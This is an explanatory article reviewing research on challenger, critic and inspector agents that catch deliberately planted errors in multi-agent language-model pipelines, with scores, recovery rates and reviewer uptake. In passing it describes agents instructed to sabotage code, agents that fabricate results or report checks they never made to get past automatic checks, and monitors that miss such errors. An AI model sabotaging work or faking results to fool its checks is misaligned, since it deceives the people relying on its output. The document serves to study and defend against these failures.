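# Challenger, critic and inspector agents for catching planted errors in multi-agent pipelines

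## What are challengers, critics and inspectors, and what is a planted error?

A multi-agent pipeline is a set of software agents in which the output of some is the input of others. Each agent is a large language model with a role, instructions and often tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It takes actions and sends messages to other agents. The model an agent runs on is its backbone model, and developers often use one backbone for the whole pipeline. Developers build these pipelines to write software, answer questions from documents and run scientific simulations. A drawback of dividing the work is that when one agent's message contains a mistake, every agent that depends on the message works from that mistake.

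A common defence against mistakes is to give an agent the job of catching them. A challenger is a working agent that is also instructed to dispute faulty messages it receives. A critic, or reviewer, comments on, accepts or rejects another agent's work. An inspector is an extra agent that reads the messages between other agents and can flag, block or rewrite them. To test how well these roles work, researchers use planted errors, which are mistakes they deliberately put into an agent's output so that they know where each one is and can follow it.

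### One wrong number in a three-agent pipeline

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests six systems, one of which, Self-collaboration, divides its work among an analyst, a coder and a tester. For example, a shopkeeper might ask such a pipeline for a program that adds up a list of daily sales. The analyst's plan is to go through the list from the first entry to the last and return the total. The coder writes a loop that starts at position 1, but Python lists start at position 0, so the loop skips the first day. The tester runs the code on a sample week that happens to begin with a day of no sales, gets the right total and approves the program. The shopkeeper then enters sales of 40, 25 and 35, and the program returns 60 instead of 100.

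The mistake didn't cause a crash. Huang and colleagues use this same mistake, starting a loop at the wrong position (0 or 1), as an example of an error that can't be found without understanding the task, since the faulty line looks like correct code. A missing colon is much easier to catch. Self-collaboration runs its code through an external compiler, which stops on a missing colon but not on a wrong starting position.

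Each of the three roles could catch the mistake at a different point. The tester could act as a challenger by comparing the loop with the analyst's plan and objecting before running anything. A critic would read the finished code and reject it because the loop misses position 0, leaving the coder to fix it. An inspector would intercept the code between the coder and the tester and change the 1 to a 0, so the tester would never see the faulty version.

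### Who can talk to whom

The shopkeeper's pipeline is linear, so messages go one way, from analyst to coder to tester. In a flat structure, the agents talk to one another in both directions, with nobody in charge. A hierarchical structure combines the two, with one-way links between levels and discussion within a level, as when two agents debate and a judge decides. The structure determines how far an error spreads and who can object to it. In a strictly linear pipeline, the tester cannot send an objection back to the coder, so the developer must add a return path or let the tester make the repair.

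When Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty, average scores on a scale of 0 to 100 fell by 23.7 points in linear systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 5.5 in hierarchical ones. They attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same answer. But each system kept its own roles and prompts, so part of the gap may come from those differences rather than the structure.

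Real pipelines mix these forms. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) test six workflows, including parallel voting and repeated rounds of feedback. Points where several branches meet need especially close checking. In *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) found that an agent merging conflicting inputs tends to drop a requirement that came from only one branch, and the finished product can still look complete.

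### What each role sees and may do

A challenger sees only the messages delivered to it, and it can only object to them. The Challenger that Huang and colleagues tested against planted errors is just a passage of text in each agent's profile, the standing description of its role. In it, they warn the agent that one of its partners is a saboteur and ask it to label each incoming message safe or unsafe. They reasoned that most agents stick to their assigned task even when the backbone model is capable of noticing a problem outside it.

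Inspectors see more and act earlier. Huang and colleagues' Inspector intercepts every message, reads it with the conversation history, and either lets it through or rewrites it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a more elaborate design, which splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. A claim that follows from the record is green and goes through. A claim that contradicts the record is red and goes back for correction with the conflicting evidence. All other claims are yellow, and a setting determines whether they skip further checks, always get them, or get them only when they come from agents whose output many others rely on.

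Critics usually judge one agent's work at the moment it hands that work in. A recent example comes from Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*. Their system, Paimon, runs simulations of atoms and molecules with a separate agent for each scientific program, and a committee of critics checks each agent's subtask. A critic receives the agent's full history, including its instructions, its use of tools and the results, and casts one of four votes:

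- Pass, if the agent followed its instructions and the critic finds no error.
- Concern, for a possible problem that is not a definite error.
- Reject, for a definite error.
- Malicious, if the agent knows that it has failed and invents results to get past the automatic checks.

A single Malicious vote fails the subtask. The work goes back for revision, with a summary of the complaints, if any critic votes Reject or more than half of the committee votes Concern. Otherwise it passes. The published set-up has two critics, so one Concern vote isn't enough to require a revision. If the critics still object after the agent has used all its allowed revisions, the subtask fails.

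Simulations take a lot of computing time, so the committee checks the agent that writes scripts for LAMMPS, a molecular dynamics program, before its job goes to the computer cluster. It checks the other agents when they report that they have finished. In tests of the LAMMPS agent, Park and colleagues ran the critics on GPT-5 and the agent on the smaller GPT-5-mini because, they say, the agent cannot correct wrong guidance from its critics.

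They worry most about what they call silent errors, which let a simulation run normally and give plausible but wrong results. The shopkeeper's loop is an example. In a thermal conductivity task, the agent often left out an option that the heat calculation needs, and adding the committee raised the share of correct scripts from 72% to 95%. In a harder task, depositing copper on a surface, the relevant guidance was scattered across two documents, and the share rose only from 19% to 34%. The errors in both tasks were the agent's own mistakes, not planted ones.

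### Why ordinary agents pass errors on

Pipelines need these roles partly because ordinary agents often do not check what they receive. *Maat* (2026) describes how downstream agents may treat a wrong value as authoritative and build increasingly coherent output around it, so that an invented discount ends up in a tidy but incorrect invoice. Each reworking can also hide the error further, so *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) argues for checking a message before the next agent transforms it. Role instructions add to the problem. In Camel, a system in which a "user" agent directs an "assistant" agent, Huang and colleagues found that the assistant struggles to recognise bad instructions because its role is to follow instructions.

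Agents can get a question wrong after reading an upstream message even when they can answer it correctly without the message. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five backbone models on five sets of questions, some about databases and the rest about written passages. The models answered with and without the evidence for the right answer, and in each case with and without the actual message from an upstream agent. An item counted as solvable alone if the model got it right in at least two of three runs with the evidence but without the message. Across all pairings of model and question set, there were 2,667 such items, and the models got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong when they had both the evidence and the message. In the worst pairing, the share was 32%.

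The average understates the effect of a wrong message, because many of the 2,667 items came with a correct one. On the database questions, the upstream agent was wrong 92 times. GPT-4o-mini answered 17 of those 92 correctly without the message, but got 11 of the 17 wrong when it saw the message. In 77 of the 82 new mistakes that Gong and colleagues audited, the model gave the upstream agent's specific wrong answer.

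Gong and colleagues tried relabelling the message as unverified tool output, but this did not change the switching where they had enough items to tell. Explicitly instructing the models to put the evidence first did not reduce it either. In the written reasoning that annotators examined, the models typically cited the right evidence and then followed the wrong answer. Withholding all messages is no solution, because some messages correct answers that the model would have got wrong, so somebody has to tell the good messages from the bad. When the models had the evidence, help and harm nearly cancelled, for an average effect of −0.6 percentage points. The experiment covers a single handoff, ideal evidence and questions with definite answers, so the rates may differ in longer exchanges or open-ended work.

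Agents behave similarly in complete runs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, using a language model to annotate them. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of those 68, the contradiction was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. Another agent flagged the error in only 3 of the 95 runs. Because the sample excludes runs that agents rescued, it cannot show how often agents succeed in rescuing a run.

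### Scoring a critic on 100 messages

Suppose a pipeline produces 100 messages, 10 of them faulty. A critic flags 8 of the faulty messages and 9 of the 90 correct ones. The pipeline changes its answer after 6 of the 8 justified flags. The new answer is right in 4 of these cases and wrong in a new way in the other 2, which are miscorrections.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
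| Recall | Faulty messages that the critic flags | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| False alarm rate | Correct messages that the critic flags as wrong | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Precision | Flags that point to a real error | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Uptake | Correct criticisms that change the answer carried forward | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Repair | Changes from a wrong answer to a correct one | 4 of the 6 changes (67%) |

Even with a recall of 80%, six of the ten faults still result in a wrong answer. The critic missed two, the pipeline did not act on two warnings, and two changes went wrong. The nine false alarms also take up time, and any that the pipeline acts on may introduce an error into a correct message.

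Precision depends on how common errors are, even if the critic stays the same. With 50 faulty messages in 100, this critic would raise 40 justified flags and 5 false ones, for a precision of 89%. With one faulty message in 100, precision would drop to about 7%.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Calculating any figure in the table requires knowing which ten messages are faulty. Nobody knows this in a working pipeline, which is the main reason for planting errors. Since before language models existed, engineers have tested networks and online services by deliberately delaying, losing or corrupting their traffic. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that this makes failure conditions controllable and repeatable. *Aegis* (2025) applies the idea to agents by starting from a successful run and corrupting what a chosen agent reads or writes, so the responsible agent and the type of error are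 already known.

Planting errors also lets testers control how many there are. Huang and colleagues set both the share of a faulty agent's messages that contain errors and the share of lines affected in each. By default, a fifth of the lines in every message from that agent contain errors.

Good tests pair each run that contains a planted error with a clean run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows why in a study of single agents with tools. Gurram changed one detail in an agent's first request to a tool, for instance from London to Manchester, and the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% over 1,085 pairs. Without the clean runs, a reader might blame the planted error for all the wrong answers, but more than half of the answers were wrong without it, partly because the test software did not show agents the format the tools required. Yu and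 colleagues pair whole multi-agent runs and compare the messages inside them, which helps distinguish agents that adopt an error from those that correct it.

An agent that relies on a planted falsehood has not necessarily ignored a correction, since it may not have received one yet. *SSCBench* (2026) makes this point from 1,191 runs with planted faults and asks testers to establish that the agent had timely evidence against the error.

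Planted errors also differ from natural ones in frequency. Suspicion helps a critic in a test that corrupts every message from one agent, but the same critic will have much lower precision where errors are rare. The Challenger's instructions warn of a saboteur, which is true in such a test but would usually be false in ordinary use. Tests also tend to plant one fault at a time, whereas Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault in 34 of their 95 failed runs.

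The kinds of error also differ. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 42% of the failures began with a wrong decision despite adequate information, and 26% began with a fabrication, such as reporting a check the agent never made. Language models asked to write bugs produce a narrower range of errors. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), 46.4% of the model-written bugs were faulty conditions and 21.9% were boundary errors, like the one in the shopkeeper's loop. Real students' errors were more varied, and 28.3% fitted none of the named categories.

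Planted errors were easier to detect than real ones in two studies. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of automated peer review, planted contradictions in scientific papers, and every review system did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 147 errors from published corrections. Its sentence-level F1, a score from 0 to 100% that combines recall and precision, was 10.6%, far below its result on artificial errors. Both studies used documents rather than messages between agents, but they suggest that a critic's recall on planted errors is more likely to overstate than to understate what it would catch in real work.

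## How much of the damage from planted errors do they undo?

Huang and colleagues added a Challenger and an Inspector to two systems that each had one faulty agent. Together, the two roles restored 93% to 96% of the points lost to the planted errors in one system and 55% to 59% in the other. In newer tests, recovery was high when a critic's report went to an agent that could change the work, but the critic gave much less protection when it worked from the same faulty information as the other agents.

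### One faulty agent at a time

The experiment covers two systems for each structure. The linear ones are Self-collaboration and MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with five employees. The flat ones are Camel and SPP, in which a single model plays two to five characters. The hierarchical ones are MAD, where two debaters argue before a judge, and AgentVerse, which recruits a team of experts and has a critic check their solution.

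All six systems write programs for the 164 short problems of HumanEval, a standard coding test. Four of them also solve 50 arithmetic puzzles with hidden traps, translate 100 ambiguous Chinese sentences, and pick the better chatbot answer in each of 80 pairs. All scores run from 0 to 100.

One agent at a time is faulty, usually the one that does the main work, such as the coder. The other agents are not told. Huang and colleagues use two methods to make the agent faulty. In AutoTransform, a language model rewrites the agent's role description so that the agent still does its job but makes mistakes. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages on their way to the other agents.

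AutoTransform is closer to an agent that is itself unreliable, but testers have little control over the number of errors. When asked to put errors in 20% of its lines of code, a GPT-3.5 agent put them in 1.6% on average. When asked for 40%, it averaged 9.5%, with a maximum of 90%. The testers used AutoInject to compare types and rates of error because it let them set the share of lines changed.

The average loss from AutoTransform rose from 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 to 18.2 with the better model, GPT-4o, while the loss from AutoInject hardly changed (12.1 and 11.3). According to Huang and colleagues, faulty GPT-3.5 agents gradually lose track of the instruction to make mistakes once their teammates ask for corrections, and GPT-4o agents follow it more reliably.

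### What the errors cost without a defence

The average losses for the three structures combine both models and both methods, and the individual losses vary widely, especially for the linear systems. The paper's abstract gives these averages as percentages, but they are points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Structure | GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | GPT-3.5, AutoInject | GPT-4o, AutoTransform | GPT-4o, AutoInject | Average loss |
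|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17.4 | 17.4 | 37.1 | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| Flat | 10.4 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 6.4 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 5.5 |

Systems with the same structure can also differ a lot. On the coding problems, with GPT-3.5 and AutoInject, the hierarchical system MAD lost 8.5 points, while AgentVerse, which is also hierarchical and has a critic, lost 23.2, as many as the linear MetaGPT. In an additional test with Llama 3.1 70B, the hierarchical systems again lost the least, but under AutoInject the flat systems lost more than the linear ones (40.2 points versus 35.1).

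Planted errors lowered scores most on code, by an average of 22.6 points, followed by arithmetic (9.9), judging chatbot answers (5.4) and translation (4.7). One wrong line can make a program fail its tests, while a translation with one odd word still earns most of its marks. Huang and colleagues report that agents often overlook errors in judging and translation because these tasks have no strict standard of correctness, so the small losses there don't mean that agents caught more errors.

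Ordinary teammates already undo some of the damage. When AutoTransform makes a single GPT-3.5 agent faulty, the agent's score on the coding problems falls from 58.4 to 3.9, whereas the average score of the six multi-agent systems falls from 64.7 to 44.9. The Challenger and the Inspector therefore have to deal with the errors that the ordinary agents don't correct.

### What the Challenger and the Inspector restored

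The Challenger and Inspector resemble the two methods for planting errors, AutoTransform and AutoInject. The Challenger changes role descriptions, as AutoTransform does, and the Inspector changes messages on their way between agents, as AutoInject does.

Huang and colleagues tested the roles on the coding problems in Self-collaboration and Camel, which they chose to represent the two weaker structures. Another version of the same paper, *The Resilience of Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), has the complete results:

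| System and condition | No added role | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration, no fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Self-collaboration, AutoTransform | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Self-collaboration, AutoInject | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| Camel, no fault | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| Camel, AutoTransform | 32.5 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.7 |
| Camel, AutoInject | 29.3 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

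The paper's best-known figure, 96.4%, comes from the second row. AutoTransform cut Self-collaboration's score from 76.2 to 43.3, a loss of 32.9 points. With both roles the score returned to 75.0, a gain of 31.7 points. The share of the loss that the roles restored is

(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 31.7 / 32.9 = 96.4%.

The same calculation for the other conditions gives much more varied results:

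| System and method | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration, AutoTransform | 83% | 95% | 96% |
| Self-collaboration, AutoInject | 88% | 76% | 93% |
| Camel, AutoTransform | 37% | 31% | 55% |
| Camel, AutoInject | 33% | 45% | 59% |

So 96.4% is the best of twelve results, from one system, one task and one way of planting errors. It is calculated only from final scores, although Huang and colleagues describe it in the abstract as "recovering up to 96.4% errors made by faulty agents", which sounds like the share of errors that the roles caught. Self-collaboration solved 125 of the 164 problems without a fault, 71 with the faulty coder, and 123 with the faulty coder and both roles. These totals don't show how many errors the agents flagged, how many flags were right or how many repairs failed, so nobody can calculate either role's recall or precision from them.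 In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues claim only that the methods "can recover partial performance", which fits all the rows.

Using both roles was better than using either alone in every faulty condition, though sometimes only slightly. With Self-collaboration and AutoTransform, the Inspector alone scored 74.4, solving one problem fewer than both roles together. Neither role was better overall. In Camel, each role worked best against the method it mirrors, but in Self-collaboration each worked best against the other method.

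Huang and colleagues don't explain why Camel recovered so much less, but its design suggests a reason. Camel has only two agents, and the faulty one writes all the code. When the healthy agent complains, the faulty agent revises the code, and AutoInject then changes the new version as well. With planted errors and no added role, Camel's failed runs also had longer conversations than its successful ones, averaging 11.6 rounds compared with 8.9.

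### Broken code and wrong results

Huang and colleagues also compared two types of planted error in code. A syntactic error breaks the rules of the programming language, like a missing colon, and usually stops the program from running. A semantic error lets the program run but makes its result wrong, like the shopkeeper's loop that skipped the first day. In a sample of 80 semantic errors that AutoInject produced, the most common were wrong positions and ranges (23), followed by wrong calculations (20) and faulty logic (12).

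Semantic errors did more harm on average. With GPT-3.5, the six systems' average score fell from 64.7 to 39.1 with semantic errors and to 47.8 with syntactic ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to language models being trained on huge amounts of code that runs, so syntactic errors are unusual in their training data while semantic errors are not.

The difference between the two types varied greatly from system to system, however:

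| System | No fault | Semantic errors | Syntactic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Camel | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| SPP | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| MAD | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

In SPP and AgentVerse, syntactic errors did more harm than semantic ones. Much of the average difference between the two types comes from Self-collaboration, whose compiler catches syntactic errors. Without that system, the gap shrinks from 8.6 points to 3.4. A developer who can run the code therefore gets most of the protection against syntactic errors from an ordinary program, and needs a critic mainly for semantic ones. AutoInject plants semantic errors by default, so the recovery figures above are for the harder type.

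The number of faulty messages affected the score more than the number of errors in each. When a fifth of the faulty agent's messages had errors in a fifth of their lines, the average score was 60.6. Putting errors in all its messages lowered the score to 39.1, while tripling the errors in each affected message, with the share of messages still at a fifth, lowered it only to 53.8. Huang and colleagues explain that a message full of errors attracts attention, and other agents then ask for corrections. A critic that does well against a few very bad messages may therefore do worse against many slightly faulty ones.

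### Planted errors that raised the score

In some runs the planted errors made the results better. MAD's score on the coding problems rose from 62.2 without planted errors to 67.1 with syntactic ones. MAD's largest improvement under AutoInject was 12.1%, on judging chatbot answers with GPT-3.5.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons. One is double checking. In an example from Camel, a program for calculating Fibonacci numbers already had a wrong line, and AutoInject planted another error just below it. The second agent asked for a correction to the planted error without mentioning the older one, and the first agent fixed both when it went back over the code. The other reason is that agents running on the same model tend to think alike, and a planted error can push the discussion away from a mistake they all share.

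In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) found a different cause in a small model, Gemma 3 4B. It solved 30.5% of the HumanEval problems with a normal engineer and 40.2% with one instructed to plant errors. The normal role description often led the model to write long plans and no code, while the error-planting description seems to have accidentally kept it focused on the code.

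The recovery calculation treats the clean score as the level to get back to, but a second check can also fix mistakes that the clean system makes. The 123 problems that Self-collaboration solved with both roles need not all be among the 125 it solved without a fault. The roles may have missed more than two of the damaged problems and made up the difference by fixing problems that the clean system got wrong. The share restored can therefore exceed 100%, and where planted errors raise the score, there is no loss to restore. Testers can separate repaired damage from other fixes by comparing results problem by problem.

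The added roles also affect runs without planted errors. Adding the Challenger lowered Self-collaboration's score on these runs from 76.2 to 74.6, a drop that matters more when errors are rare.

### How far these results apply

The recovery tests ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations behind the models available in late 2026. Their scores without planted errors, 76.2 for Self-collaboration and 62.2 for Camel, are the same as in the other GPT-3.5 runs. Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and the reasoning model o1-mini, but only to measure the damage.

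The tests also cover only 164 short coding problems and two of the six systems. Each problem is worth 0.6 points, so a difference of one or two points between roles comes from only a few problems. The results don't show how much a Challenger would help translators, or whether an Inspector would add anything to MAD, which already has a judge.

The comparison also changes two things at once. The ordinary agents didn't know that a teammate was faulty, but the Challenger is told that there is a saboteur, and the Inspector is told that there may be one. Some of the improvement may come from this warning and the rest from the new duty to check. Huang and colleagues have no runs in which agents have the duty without the warning, so their results can't separate the two effects.

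### More kinds of fault

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests two newer models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, with 15 types of fault, including impossible plans, lost information, invented facts, contradictory requests and duplicated messages. It runs both models in three systems. MetaGPT writes code, Camel shops on a simulated website, and Table-Critic answers questions about tables. Table-Critic has a checking role built in. A generator gives an answer with its reasoning, a judge looks for errors, and if it finds any, a refiner corrects them and the cycle repeats.

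The robustness score is the share of the tasks a system solves without a fault that it still solves with one. It doesn't measure how much of the loss is restored, so it can be fairly high even if no agent has repaired anything. For example, if all the problems that Self-collaboration solved with a fault were among those it solved without one, its robustness score against AutoTransform would be about 57% with no added role and 98% with both.

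When its plans contained faults, Table-Critic kept more than 89% of its tasks with both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5. MetaGPT kept 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5 when it received a plan it could not carry out. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to Table-Critic's cycle of criticism and correction. They reason that MetaGPT's agents work in a fixed order, so one bad plan affects every later step. But the two systems were tested on different tasks, and answering a question about a table may depend less on a plan than writing a program does. The difference is therefore consistent with a useful critic but doesn't measure how much the critic contributed.

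Jia and colleagues tested a fault called blind trust, in which they told Table-Critic's judge to trust the generator unconditionally and then planted errors in the generator's reasoning. With GPT-5, the system still solved only 6% of the tasks it had solved without the fault. With DeepSeek-V3 it still solved 71%, because that judge often ignored the instruction and checked anyway. The model that followed instructions better did worse because the correction cycle was of little use once the judge stopped looking for errors.

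Table-Critic also did badly when the user's request was contradictory or vague, keeping only 17% to 41% of its tasks, while MetaGPT kept at most 14%. A judge that checks an answer against a faulty request may not detect the problem.

Several faults needed no critic. MetaGPT kept more than 90% of its tasks after losing important information, because all its agents can find the missing part in a shared pool of messages. It kept more than 93% when Jia and colleagues duplicated messages or sent them in circles, because fixed rules filter out such messages before any agent reads them. Automatic retries corrected every tool-use error that triggered them.

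The experiments by Yu and colleagues also show that the damage depends heavily on where an error enters. The researchers gave six workflows questions that require facts from several documents, and planted errors either in one agent's input or in the material that all the agents share. Averaged over the workflows, an error in one agent's input lowered performance by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error in the shared material lowered it by 16 to 27.

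Feedback helped against shared errors with one model but apparently not with another. With Qwen2.5-14B, a workflow with repeated rounds of feedback fell from 34% to 28%, while a mesh of densely connected agents fell from 38% to 8%. With the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, every multi-agent workflow, including the one with feedback, lost between 21 and 33 points. An agent that gives feedback can't easily correct an error that is also in its own source.

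### Giving the critic a fixer

McAllister and colleagues isolate the effect of correction better. They use the same 164 coding problems as Huang and colleagues and two linear versions of MetaGPT. In both, a product manager, an architect and a project manager prepare the work for a faulty engineer, and a reviewer then reads the engineer's code. In the basic version, the reviewer writes a report but no agent acts on it, so the engineer's code is the final answer. In the other version, a report of a problem goes to a new agent, the fixer, which can change the code.

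Their reviewer has instructions to review the code for correctness but no warning about a saboteur, so its success can't come from suspicion. All the agents in a run use the same backbone model, so the reviewer and the fixer are no more capable than the faulty engineer.

They tested five sizes of each of two open model families, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. The smallest models lost almost nothing because they solved few problems in the first place. The losses were much larger in the four models with at least 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model:

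| Backbone model | No fault | Faulty engineer | Faulty engineer, with fixer | Share of loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.1 | 56.7 | 78.7 | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.1 | 60.4 | 81.1 | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.5 | 70.7 | 92.1 | 103% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 97.6 | 43.9 | 97.0 | 99% |

Without a fixer, the faulty engineer lowered the largest Qwen model's score by 53.7 points. With one, the faulty runs scored 0.6 points below the clean runs. The fixer changed the clean scores by about one point at most in these four models. McAllister and colleagues conclude that the weakness Huang and colleagues found in linear systems may come from the lack of a correction stage rather than from the linear structure.

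McAllister and colleagues' results are good evidence that a reviewer with a fixer can undo most of the damage from one faulty agent in short programs, but weaker evidence that they undo all of it. With the fixer in place, there was no statistically significant difference between clean and faulty runs, but 164 problems are too few to rule out a moderate loss. With Gemma 3 12B, 11 problems were solved only in the clean run and 3 only in the faulty run. The largest models had 27 billion parameters, and the saboteur's instructions never changed in response to the reviewer. In large software projects, errors that depend on several files are probably harder to find.

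McAllister and colleagues also looked at each planted fault that survived, including 19 with the four larger models. The reviewer approved the faulty code in 7 of these 19 cases. In 11, it reported a problem, but the fixer's version still failed the tests. In the last, the reviewer described the error correctly, but its report happened to contain the phrase the software treated as approval, so the fixer never ran.

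## When a critic spots an error, does it get fixed?

An error often goes unfixed even after a critic spots it. A criticism fixes a wrong answer only if the critic flags it (detection), the pipeline changes the answer it carries forward (uptake), and the new answer is right (repair).

Each step can only work on what the previous one lets through, so the share of wrong answers that criticism fixes is a product:

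share fixed = recall × uptake × repair.

Suppose a critic flags 90 of 100 wrong answers. The solver, the agent that writes the answers, changes its answer after 40% of these warnings, and half of the new answers are right. The pipeline then fixes 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 18% of the wrong answers. A perfect critic would raise this only to 20%, but a solver that changed its answer twice as often would raise it to 36%. A critic that flagged only 60% of the wrong answers would still get 27% of them fixed if the solver changed its answer after 90% of the warnings.

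Precision doesn't appear in the product. A critic that flags only the most obvious errors can have very high precision and still miss most errors.

### A precise reviewer with little influence

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the steps separately on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The errors were the agents' own, not planted. Every agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and the same model judged the submitted answers against reference solutions.

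They compared four designs. In the first, a model answers once. The other three allow up to three submissions. The second is a single agent that gets a hint after each failure and a short record of its earlier attempts. The third is a pipeline in which a planner breaks down the problem, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer either approves it or sends it back with a diagnosis and instructions for fixing it. In the fourth, three equal agents discuss one shared answer, which any of them can reject or revise, and they submit it only when all three approve.

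| Design | Right at first submission | Right in the end | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 |
| Single agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 |
| Peer discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 |

The final scores depend on a judge that has the reference answers, which a pipeline in ordinary use wouldn't have. The first-submission scores are closer to what a user would get. The reviewer pipeline is 5.8 points behind peer discussion on those scores, compared with 4.0 points on the final scores.

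The reviewer pipeline generated about eight times as many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) as the single agent, and peer discussion generated about thirteen times as many. Both group designs used about 5.5 million extra tokens for each additional problem solved. The single agent never received an equal token budget, so some of the groups' advantage may come from the extra computation. On the two easiest of the ten difficulty levels, the groups scored at most about two points higher than the single agent.

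The reviewer was more precise than the discussing peers, yet its warnings had much less effect:

| Measure | Reviewer pipeline | Peer discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Recall | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Uptake | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair, when the answer changed | 15.1% | 30.6% |
| Guided repair (uptake × repair) | 5.1% | 28.6% |

The pipeline changed its answer after 1,766 of 5,253 correct warnings and reached the right answer about 270 times. The peers changed their answer after 4,876 of 5,214 correct warnings and reached the right answer about 1,490 times. A stricter method of comparing answers gave almost the same counts of changed answers.

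Uptake explains more of the difference than repair does, but not all of it. If the pipeline had matched the peers' uptake but kept its own repair rate, its guided repair would have risen from 5.1% to about 14%, still only half of theirs. The reviewer was the better detector only in that its alarms were more often justified, since it missed 24.6% of the wrong answers, compared with 12.8% for the peers. Because of its low uptake, the pipeline was also better at ignoring false alarms.

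In one published example, the reviewer proposed a wrong correction and the executor didn't adopt it. The problem asks for the largest starting value that keeps a sequence bounded, and the executor answered 1. The reviewer objected twice and the second time proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), but the pipeline submitted 1 anyway. Yang and colleagues present this as a correct warning that the pipeline ignored. However, the reference answer is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, which is very slightly larger than the reviewer's value, so the answer would still have been wrong if the executor had followed the advice.

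In an example from peer discussion, the group had to find every possible final number after repeatedly pairing the numbers from 1 to 1,024 and replacing each pair with its difference. The shared answer was all the even numbers from 0 to 1,024. One peer correctly proposed stopping at 1,022, the system replaced the shared answer with this version, and the group approved and submitted it.

### Changing how the criticism reaches the solver

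In the original pipeline, the executor receives the reviewer's comments in a separate advice field of its instructions. Yang and colleagues tested two alternatives on the full set of problems, keeping the model, the reviewer and the number of attempts the same. In the first, the executor had to begin its reply by acknowledging the reviewer's comments. In the second, the software put the comments next to the current answer in the executor's main working context, the text from which it writes its next attempt.

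| Version | Right in the end | Wrong answers left unchanged | Uptake | Guided repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 85.2% | 48.8% | 33.6% | 5.1% |
| Forced acknowledgement | 82.5% | 79.2% | 20.0% | 3.2% |
| Criticism in working context | 86.3% | 69.8% | 24.7% | 4.4% |
| Peer discussion | 89.2% | 26.2% | 93.5% | 28.6% |

Requiring the executor to acknowledge the criticism made every result worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the executor could easily comply by writing the acknowledgement without changing its answer. They tested only one wording, so a different form of acknowledgement might work better.

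Placing the criticism in the working context helped, but it's less clear why. This version beat forced acknowledgement on every measure in the table and solved about 46 more problems than the original pipeline, yet its uptake was lower than the original's. (The paper gives two sets of uptake figures for these versions. The other set, 17.5% and 22.7%, is lower still.) Yang and colleagues suggest that the change may have helped the executor solve some problems before they reached the stage at which uptake is measured, leaving a different set of cases. That is plausible, but it means the experiment doesn't show that moving the criticism raises uptake above the original level.

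Allowing more rounds of review before each submission had a similar effect on accuracy. It also raised the final score to 86.3%, but used 557,000 tokens per problem.

### Why the comparison has no single explanation

The reviewer pipeline and the discussion group differ not only in how they deliver criticism but also in their instructions, memories, number of rounds and rules about who must approve an answer. Those rules directly explain some of the peers' high uptake, because a peer who objects can also supply the replacement, while a reviewer in the pipeline has to persuade the executor.

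The pipeline's limit of two review rounds per submission may matter too. In the bounded-sequence example, the reviewer raised its second objection in the last round, and the old answer then went straight to the judge. Objections like this may lower the measured uptake even if the executor would have accepted them.

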